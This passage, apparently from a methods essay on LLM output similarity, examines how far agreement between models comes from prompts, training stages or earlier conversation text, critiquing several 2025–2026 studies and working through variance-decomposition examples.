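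The index also depended on how the stories were labelled. For 40 prompts and their nearest neighbours, Payam reviewed AI-drafted labels for 14 features without seeing the prompts or knowing which model wrote each story. On this sample, the index was 0.380 with the collection's original labels and 0.187 with his. He doesn't claim that his labels are more accurate, so the size of the effect remains uncertain by about a factor of two.

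Payam rightly refuses to call the remaining similarity independent of the prompt. His index only compares one set of prompts with another, and similarly worded prompts can require different stories. When he checked 120 pairs by hand, he judged only two to be nearly equivalent. He also had no human responses to compare with, because the collection's prompts were derived from human stories and no person had written a story in response to them.

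The index also can't detect habits that the models show on every prompt. Suppose two models' stories have distances of 0.5 for matched prompts and 0.3 for the same prompt, which gives an index of 0.4. If we add an equal number of features on which all the models always make the same choice, such as a hopeful ending, the distance on those features is zero in both cases. The averages fall to 0.25 and 0.15, but the index is still 0.4.

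It therefore measures only similarity that depends on the particular prompt. This includes both choices the prompt forces and free choices that similarly trained models make in the same way, like the river for time. To find habits that appear whatever the prompt, a tester can compare D_matched itself with the distance between people's stories for the same two prompts. If models' stories for different prompts are closer together than people's are, neither prompt can explain the difference.

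### Tracing agreement to base models

If training makes models agree, the agreement could arise at different stages. Developers first train a *base model* to continue ordinary text. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 models from four providers proposed similar scientific hypotheses, which they consider consistent with preference training having narrowed the models' output. But the models may also have been trained on the same scientific papers, and we can't tell when the agreement arose from the finished models alone.

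Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked at earlier stages of training. They gave the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* to two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers had released versions from several stages. Once the models had been fine-tuned on example answers, each model's answers to most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only a little. *The One-Word Census* found a similar pattern for agreement with other models. In three open training pipelines, this first fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the most common answers.

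That could mean fine-tuning creates the preference or reveals one the base model already had. To find out, Fortier's team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The resulting model still had a clear favourite comparison for every topic except hope, so it can't have copied those favourites from the examples.

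The team then trained new versions with one extra metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor was the one the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it was the model's sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. Training on an unlikely metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no lasting effect, and the model still compared time to a river.

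Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify these preferences but not introduce them is too strong, because unlikely metaphors about time took hold in their own experiment after five to seven repetitions. Their results suggest instead that a few examples readily strengthen an existing preference, while a new one takes more of them. Commercial fine-tuning uses far more data, so it could introduce preferences that this experiment didn't.

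They also tested three base models. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers much more alike, without any further training. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic under this assistant-style prompt.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
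|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a base model can repeat itself heavily before any fine-tuning. The evidence for agreement between models is more mixed. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but Llama compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief. The models were all small, and five topics are too few to show how often base models agree.

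The result does not rule out the prompt as a cause. The base models converged only when the wording encouraged it. In another version, the researchers put three familiar metaphors before the request, which also narrowed the answers. When they replaced these with metaphors about nature, the answers shifted towards images such as mist and fog. Most likely, early training makes some answers easy to produce and the prompt brings them out.

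Base models can show chatbot influence too. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its early training data may have included more assistant-style text. They didn't examine the data, so they can't say where any of the preferences came from. Ordinary word frequency didn't predict the favourites in their preliminary analysis, and it didn't predict the top answers in Parikh's either.

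### A contested case: self-referential prompts

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) drew a more ambitious conclusion from agreement between models. The researchers told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "Focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state, and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked each model to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives.

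The researchers also collected adjectives after a request to write about Roman history, after a request for ideas about consciousness, and with no preliminary prompt. They embedded each list of five adjectives and calculated the average cosine similarity between lists.

| Preliminary prompt | Mean similarity | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| self-referential | 0.657 | 9,591 |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 8,646 |
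| none | 0.603 | 12,720 |
| ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 10,731 |

Berg and colleagues argue that models trained separately on different data should describe such an unusual situation in different ways. The models' descriptions converged instead, which may point to a shared "attractor state", a stable internal condition that different models settle into when they attend to their own processing. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious, but they think the agreement is hard to explain as role-play.

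The weak point is the assumption that separately trained models should differ. In Parikh's census, models from more than 20 labs named the same tree 95% of the time, which can be explained without a special internal state. Companies' training data also overlaps a great deal, and the overlap presumably includes writing about meditation and attention. Berg and colleagues themselves acknowledge that models might draw on human self-descriptions from their training text.

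A simpler explanation is that the models took their vocabulary from the prompt, which contains the words "self-referential", "loop", "focus", "present" and "disciplined". The paper prints one typical list for each of the seven models, 35 adjectives in all. Fourteen repeat a word from the prompt or a close form of it, and "present" appears in six of the seven lists. Others, such as "concentrated" and "recursive", are near-synonyms of the prompt's words.

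The same thing happened with the history prompt, which asks for an "informative text" about history and tells the model to focus and remain disciplined. In the printed lists for that condition, 17 of 35 adjectives repeat the prompt: "informative", "historical", "focused" and "disciplined". The prompt about consciousness contains few words that could describe a state, and its lists hardly repeat it. The two conditions with the most borrowed words also had the highest similarity, but borrowing can't explain why the self-referential lists were more alike than the history lists, which repeat slightly more of their prompt. Berg's team chose these lists as representative, so the counts are only suggestive, and someone with the full data should repeat them.

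Some of the adjectives, such as "quiet", "still" and "alert", aren't in the prompt, which supports the original reading. But a person who had just read instructions to focus on the present might choose them too, and the study didn't ask any people.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The 9,591 pairs come from only 139 lists, but the reported p-values, all 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ or smaller, assume that the pairs are independent. The other pair counts correspond to 132, 147 and 160 lists, although seven models with 20 lists each should give 140 per condition. More lists from the same models wouldn't help much, because the experiment used only one wording of the self-referential prompt. The researchers tried paraphrases in a separate experiment, but it tested whether models claimed to have experiences, not whether their adjectives matched.

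The average also includes pairs of lists by the same model, which make up about one pair in seven if the models contributed equally. If the self-referential prompt only made each model repeat itself more, the average would rise without any more agreement between models. Same-model pairs would have to be about 0.21 more alike to produce the whole gap of 0.029 over the history prompt, which is a large but possible increase. They would have to be about 0.51 more alike to produce the larger gap over the consciousness prompt, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

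Later work gives the attractor reading little clear support. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found that Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5-32B used overlapping introspective vocabulary, but the two models differed in which words tracked internal activity and what kind of activity they tracked. Similar vocabulary therefore needn't reflect the same internal state. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports that models' answers became less stable across repeated trials after self-referential induction. That fits poorly with a stable state, though the study tested answers about experience rather than adjectives.

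One easy, direct test would be to rewrite the self-referential prompt without its descriptive words, then write a control prompt with just as many descriptive words about something else, such as listening to rain. If the prompt supplies the vocabulary, answers should become less similar with the rewritten prompt and more similar with the control.

### Tests that separate the prompt from shared training

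For the lighthouse keepers in the running example, the tester can use four comparisons. In each, the two explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | If the prompt causes the agreement | If shared training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| people answer the same prompt | people agree about as much as models | people agree less |
| models answer matched prompts | the agreement goes when the prompt's particular demands go | the agreement persists |
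| base models answer the prompt | they agree too, if they follow the prompt | they agree if the habit comes from early training |
| less related models answer the prompt | they agree about as much | they agree less |

The best first step is usually to compare the models' answers with people's. If only one person in fifty writes about a lighthouse keeper, the prompt can't explain why the models do so 60% of the time. Published comparisons mostly suggest that the prompt doesn't fully explain the agreement between models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tasks were more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), the average correlation between two models' ratings of emotions was 0.72, compared with 0.47 between a model's ratings and people's.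 To interpret that gap fully, we would also need the correlation between separate groups of people.

The people must write their own answers, which is hard to guarantee online, as Schaeffer's abandoned survey shows. The tester could run the sessions in person or use answers that researchers collected before chatbots became common. If people agree as much as the models do, there is no extra agreement for shared training to explain. Shared training still isn't ruled out, because the models may have learned the answer from people.

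With *matched prompts*, the tester should keep the task and change the details that might suggest the answer. "Invent a person and describe their day" still leaves the subject open but shares almost no wording with the original. Several prompts are better than one, because any one of them might suggest the sea. People should answer these prompts too, so that the tester can compare how similar the models' answers are across different prompts with how similar people's answers are.

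*Base models* can show when a habit arose, but not finding the habit in one proves little, because it may come from fine-tuning or the base model may not have understood the request. The tester should try several neutral openings and avoid examples that hint at an answer. If the companies behind A and B don't release their base models, open models can only show whether the explanation is plausible.

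*Less related models* are the hardest to find, because almost every large model was trained on much of the same web text. Parikh's census allows a partial test. The top answer's share averaged 64% among 87 models from the major US, Chinese and enterprise labs, and 56% among 18 small open, persona-tuned and search models. The two groups still had the same top answer in 82 of 96 categories.

Even that small difference may not come from training data. When Parikh made the models pick their most likely word each time, many of the unusual models moved back towards the common answers, so some of their variety came from random sampling. A tester who adds a less related model should therefore check whether its most frequent answer matches the other models', as well as how often it agrees with them overall. If the new model writes about lighthouse keepers less often than A and B do, but more often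 than about anything else, it probably has the same preference and samples more randomly.

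## Dividing the variation between model, prompt and earlier text

The tests so far show whether A and B differ, but not how much of the variation in their output comes from the models and how much from the prompt and earlier text they were given. *Variance decomposition* estimates these shares by splitting the variation in a score among its sources. The score can be anything the tester can measure in every text, such as length or a judge's rating.

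For a crossed design, the usual model is

score = overall mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + residual

Suppose judges rate how personal each text sounds, from 0 to 10. The terms then have these meanings:

- The *overall mean* is the average rating of all the texts.
- The *model* term is how far one model's average over all prompts lies from the overall mean. If A sounds more personal than B whatever the prompt, this term captures it.
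- The *prompt* term is how far the average for one prompt, over all models, lies from the overall mean.
- The *interaction* is the part of a model's average on one prompt that the first three terms don't predict. It would be large if A became unusually personal only when writing about the sea.
- The *residual* is the difference between a single answer and that model's average on that prompt. It contains random word choice and anything else the tester didn't control. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly querying models about brands, warns that updates to a model can look like noise of this kind.

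The model, prompt and residual terms correspond to Kelley's person, stimulus and passing circumstances. The interaction term adds a fourth case, in which a response appears every time this model gets this prompt, but not with other models or other prompts.

This division of the variance has no separate term for shared training. If every model ends every answer with an offer of help, the habit is part of the overall mean and adds nothing to the variance. If the models agree only on certain prompts, as with the lighthouse keepers, their agreement counts towards the prompt term, so a large share for the prompt doesn't show that the prompt forced the answers.

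The model term and the interaction are both part of model identity if they recur when the tester repeats the prompt. Without repeats, the tester can't separate the interaction from chance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored the same calls on qualities such as integrity. On average, differences between calls explained 34.4% of the variance and general differences between providers explained 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% mixes the interaction between model and call with chance, because the equation has only one score for each combination.

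### A worked example

Here are invented average ratings for one prompt of each kind:

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Open prompt | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The models' averages lie 0.5 above and below the overall mean of 3.5, and the prompts' averages lie 1.5 above and below it. For A on the open prompt, these terms predict 3.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5.5. The actual average is 6, so the interaction is 0.5. It has the same size in the other three cells, though in two of them it is negative. Squaring each term and adding up the four cells gives

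prompt: 4 × 1.5² = 9

model: 4 × 0.5² = 1

interaction: 4 × 0.5² = 1

The total is 11, so the prompt accounts for 82% of the variation in the averages, the model for 9% and the interaction for 9%.

If the tester had used only the constraining prompt, both averages would be 2 and the model's share would be zero. With only the open prompt, the averages would be 6 and 4, and the model would account for all the difference. The next table shows the effect of adding prompts that give the same averages as the original two.

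| Prompts in the study | Prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| three constraining, one open | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| one of each | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| one constraining, three open | 69% | 23% | 8% |

The model's share rises from 3% to 23% although neither model's behavior changes. The choice of models matters just as much. If the tester replaced B with a close relative of A that also averaged 2 and 6, the prompt's share would be 100%. A share therefore applies only to the prompts and models in that study, so the tester should also report the difference between the models in the original units. Here, A scores 2 points higher than B on the open prompt and the same as B on the constraining one.

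Small samples are another problem. If single ratings vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester collects one answer per cell, chance alone would on average add 1 to the model's sum and 1 to the interaction's, the same values as in the example. With ten answers per cell, chance would on average add only 0.1 to each.

Testing two models gives a usable estimate of the difference between A and B but hardly any information about how much models vary in general, however many answers the study collects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error sources. Some shrink as a study adds items, prompt variants and repeats. Others, such as the choice of model, shrink only when researchers average over several designs.

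The shares also depend on what is being scored. In the plastic-bottle study, Haase and colleagues found that the model explained 41% of the variance in originality and the prompt 36%. For the number of ideas in the same answers, the model explained 51% and the prompt 4%. The ten prompts all made the same request in different words, so the prompt would probably explain a larger share in a study that also asked for poems.

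### Individual differences in the interaction

Suppose A's average rating is 6 when it writes about the sea and 4 when it writes about a city, while B's is 4 for the sea and 6 for a city. Both models average 5 overall, and so do both prompts. The model and prompt terms are therefore zero, and the interaction accounts for all the variation. Someone who compared only the models' overall averages would wrongly conclude that A and B were alike.

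Personality psychologists have long argued that individuality lies largely in such combinations of person and situation. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) tested this idea on language models in *Machine individuality*. They had 10 open models rate about 107,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, how concrete or how masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1.0, which gave 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they fitted the crossed model with words in place of prompts.

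The word explained 32.1% of the variance, and the interaction between model and word explained 16.9%. The remaining 51% was general bias, such as one model rating everything high, and residual variation. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of whether it is masculine or feminine. To check that the method wasn't creating this result, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data with no interaction 100 times for each scale, and the interaction's estimated share never exceeded about 0.03%.

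The simulation rules out chance, but the interaction could still partly reflect how models use a scale. Suppose one model rates three words 1, 4 and 7, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4 and rank the words the same way, yet the interaction accounts for 20% of the variance because the second model stays closer to the middle. Psychologists call a preference for the ends of a scale *extreme responding*. Kriegmair and Wulff count it as a response style and want to separate it from individuality, but their bias term captures only a constant shift up or down.

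A second analysis suggests that scale use explains only part of the interaction. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then made the same prediction from other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did, depending on the model. If models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, other models' deviations should have predicted about equally well. Much of the interaction therefore probably reflects how particular models rate particular words.

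Kriegmair and Wulff reserve the term "machine individuality" for the interaction, and they criticise classifiers such as Sun and colleagues' for relying mostly on general habits of style. The distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do on a new prompt than for identifying the model, since a model that rates everything one point too high is easy to recognise. Word ratings are also very different from ordinary writing, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether differences between models' ratings predict any other behaviour.

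Interactions matter in other kinds of task too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeatedly runs reasoning systems on several benchmarks, found that item difficulty and two kinds of interaction (system with benchmark, and system with item) accounted for most of the explained variance. Differences between whole reruns explained only about 1%. The systems' answers could still have varied from run to run, because about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that part would include chance variation on single items.

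### Model and persona in a simulated social network

A tester can also have several models play the same set of assigned roles. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in a simulated social network. They took personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and gave each simulated agent a name, a short biography and up to five old posts in its system prompt. Each agent ran on one of five open models, and they rotated the models so that different models played the same persona.

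The agents produced 145,090 posts and comments in 214 runs. A classifier using only the wording of a single text identified the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%. It identified the model 90% of the time for personas that were not in its training data.

The 92% and 33% aren't directly comparable, because guessing would be right 20% of the time among five models and 2.3% among 43 personas. The amount of text matters too. When Roytburg and Ippolito pooled all of an agent's posts and used a simpler set of word features, accuracy was 80% for the model and 73% for the persona. With one general-purpose encoder, the persona was easier to identify than the model (83% against 79%), but with an encoder designed to capture style, accuracy was 76% for the model and only 22% for the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model shows mainly in style and the persona in topic, which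 seems right. It is often hard to tell an agent's interests from a single short comment.

They also measured how many comments each agent received per post. The table shows how much of the variance each factor explained by itself, so the columns overlap and don't add up to 100%.

| Models in each run | Agent's own model | Persona | Own model and the others in the run | Which run it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
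| two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 26.7% | 21.9% |
| four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.7% | 4.9% |

Much of the rise in the first column comes from the experiment's design, though Roytburg and Ippolito take it as evidence that the model's influence grows as a network includes more models. In a run with two models, the number of comments an agent gets depends on its own model and on which other model is present. All the runs with four models used the same four, so the choice of other models couldn't explain any of the variation in those runs.

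The four-model runs also left out Gemma, one of the five models. The paper's robustness checks include results for smaller runs without Gemma, so the same four models can be compared at every size. In that comparison, the agent's own model explained 8.1%, 18.9% and 31.7% of the variance. Together with the other models in the run, it explained almost the same share at each size (32.1%, 32.2% and 31.7%).

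Some of the increase may still be real. In three-model runs, agents controlled by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, received 48% more comments than random mixing would predict, and in four-model runs they received 93% more. If agents had favoured gpt-oss two to one over every other model in both sets of runs, the excess would have risen from 50% to 60%. The four-model runs used only two random draws of personas, though, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

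The persona's 5.6% probably reflects little or no real effect. With 43 labels and 838 observations, even labels assigned at random would explain about 5% of the variance in the data used to fit them. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested the predictions on held-out data, the persona's figure was −7%, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average. The model's figure stayed at 32%, so in those runs the model clearly mattered more than the persona.

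The models seem to have affected engagement through the style and length of their posts. Once the analysis included these, the choice of model explained almost no additional variance. Length accounted for much of the effect, since adjusting for it roughly halved gpt-oss's lead.

### When the persona explains almost everything

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found almost the opposite. They told seven models to be an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three language models then rated the descriptions without seeing the persona. The researchers used three wordings of each persona and ran each combination 50 times, producing 3,473 conversations.

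| Source of variance | Self-report | Ratings of the description |
|---|---|---|
| persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| wording of the persona | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The main reason for the difference is the choice of personas and score. The high-symptom persona described the model as frequently losing focus and forgetting appointments, and the questionnaire then asked about such symptoms. Average self-reports ranged from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. Because the personas were so far apart on the score that the study measured, any difference between models was bound to account for a small share of the variation. Roytburg and Ippolito's personas had different interests but were not designed to attract more or fewer comments.

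The models did differ within each persona. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate the model's share of the variance in self-reports for each persona.

| Persona | Average score | Lowest and highest model average | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.7 | 7.9 and 17.9 | 53% |
| low | 1.2 | 0.0 and 2.3 | 25% |
| moderate | 18.5 | 15.7 and 22.1 | 21% |
| high | 29.0 | 25.8 and 31.3 | 47% |

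Without a persona, the model accounted for about half of the variance, compared with 0.3% across the whole study. The low persona brought the models' averages within about two points of each other, but the model still accounted for 25% of the variance because repeated answers from the same model also varied little. The percentage alone doesn't show how small those differences were.

The models' ranking also changed with the persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of the seven models without a persona and the lowest with the moderate persona. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest average without a persona but the second highest with the high persona. Such reversals largely cancel out in a model's overall average. The study's equation has no term for this interaction between model and persona, so its effect ended up in the residual. The published averages imply that the interaction explains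 about 2% of the variance in self-reports, roughly eight times the model's own share.

The wording accounted for a small share of the total variation for a similar reason. With the moderate persona, self-reports averaged 15.1 when the prompt described the symptoms on a numerical scale and 21.1 when it described them in words. With the high persona, the numerical version gave the higher average (30.1 against 28.2).

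So the two studies don't contradict each other. A developer who wants a model to describe itself as having a specified condition can expect similar results from all seven models. But the 0.3% doesn't show that the models have nearly the same tendencies when nobody assigns them a role.

### Earlier text as part of the situation

The results also change as a conversation gets longer. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. The self-reports stayed about the same, but the outside ratings of the high persona fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18. They fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude. The persona's instructions hadn't changed, so the growing conversation may have weakened their effect. But the researchers note that the topic may have drifted away from the symptoms, or that the raters may judge longer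 texts differently.

Some of the earlier text comes from the model itself. If A happens to open its first answer with a joke, the joke becomes part of the input for the second answer and makes another joke more likely. A choice that was part of the residual in the first answer becomes part of the situation for every later one. The result can look like a stable trait, but a new conversation might go differently.

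*Reading the Grain*, a 2026 series of blog posts, gives an example. It is one author's informal study, so its figures need independent confirmation. The author gave four Claude Opus models (4.5 to 4.8) a private journal and no task, at temperature 1.0. Before each new entry, the model received all the earlier entries in that journal. Each model filled 15 journals of 20 entries, making 1,200 entries in total.

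A classifier then predicted, from a single entry, which of the same model's 15 journals the entry came from. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The classifier was right 77% of the time for Opus 4.5, 58% for Opus 4.8 and 46% for Opus 4.6, the lowest of the four models. Each model's 15 journals were written with the same instructions, so the differences between them must have started with chance variation, which the earlier entries probably preserved. Someone who read only one of Opus 4.5's journals could easily have mistaken that journal's voice for the model's own.

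Neighbouring entries often share a subject or tone, so a classifier can do well on the test by matching an entry to those around it. The test therefore doesn't show that every journal had one lasting voice. A stricter version would train the classifier on the first ten entries of each journal and test it on the last ten. For Opus 4.8, the author found that entries strongly resembled their immediate neighbours but resembled more distant entries much less.

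The models also differed in how much their earlier text influenced their later entries. Opus 4.5 largely kept the tone of its first entry, whereas Opus 4.6's journals became more alike over time even when they had started differently. In terms of variance, this difference is an interaction between the model and its earlier text.

All four models changed in broadly similar ways between their early and late entries. The journal format may have caused this, but their training may have too, since all four come from the same company.

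Length distorted some of the comparisons between the models. Opus 4.6 wrote about 2,000 words per entry and Opus 4.5 about 360, and an entry counted as covering a topic if even one sentence matched. Opus 4.6 led in 13 of 15 topics before any control for length, in eight with a mild control and in five with a strict one. A classifier used to identify which model wrote an entry was right 89% of the time at first, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 71% without the first fifty words, and to 65% when the author also removed measures of length.

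The running example avoids the problem by starting a fresh conversation for every answer. For studying long conversations, the best approach is to swap the histories. Models A and B each continue some conversations that A began and some that B began. The following invented figures give the average sentence length, in words, of the new replies.

| | A began the conversation | B began the conversation |
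|---|---|---|
| A continues | 14 | 20 |
| B continues | 16 | 24 |

Most of the difference in the later replies comes from the earlier text. When each model continues a conversation it began, which is the only case an ordinary comparison would include, B's replies are 10 words longer than A's (24 against 14). Averaged over both histories, B's replies are only 3 words longer. Averaged over both models, replies are 7 words longer when B began the conversation.

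The models wrote that earlier text, so it may reflect their tendencies too. The tester can check this by comparing the opening replies of many separate conversations. If B's opening replies usually have longer sentences than A's, the difference began with the models and the conversation then reinforced it. If their sentences are equally long on average, chance probably set the pattern in each conversation.
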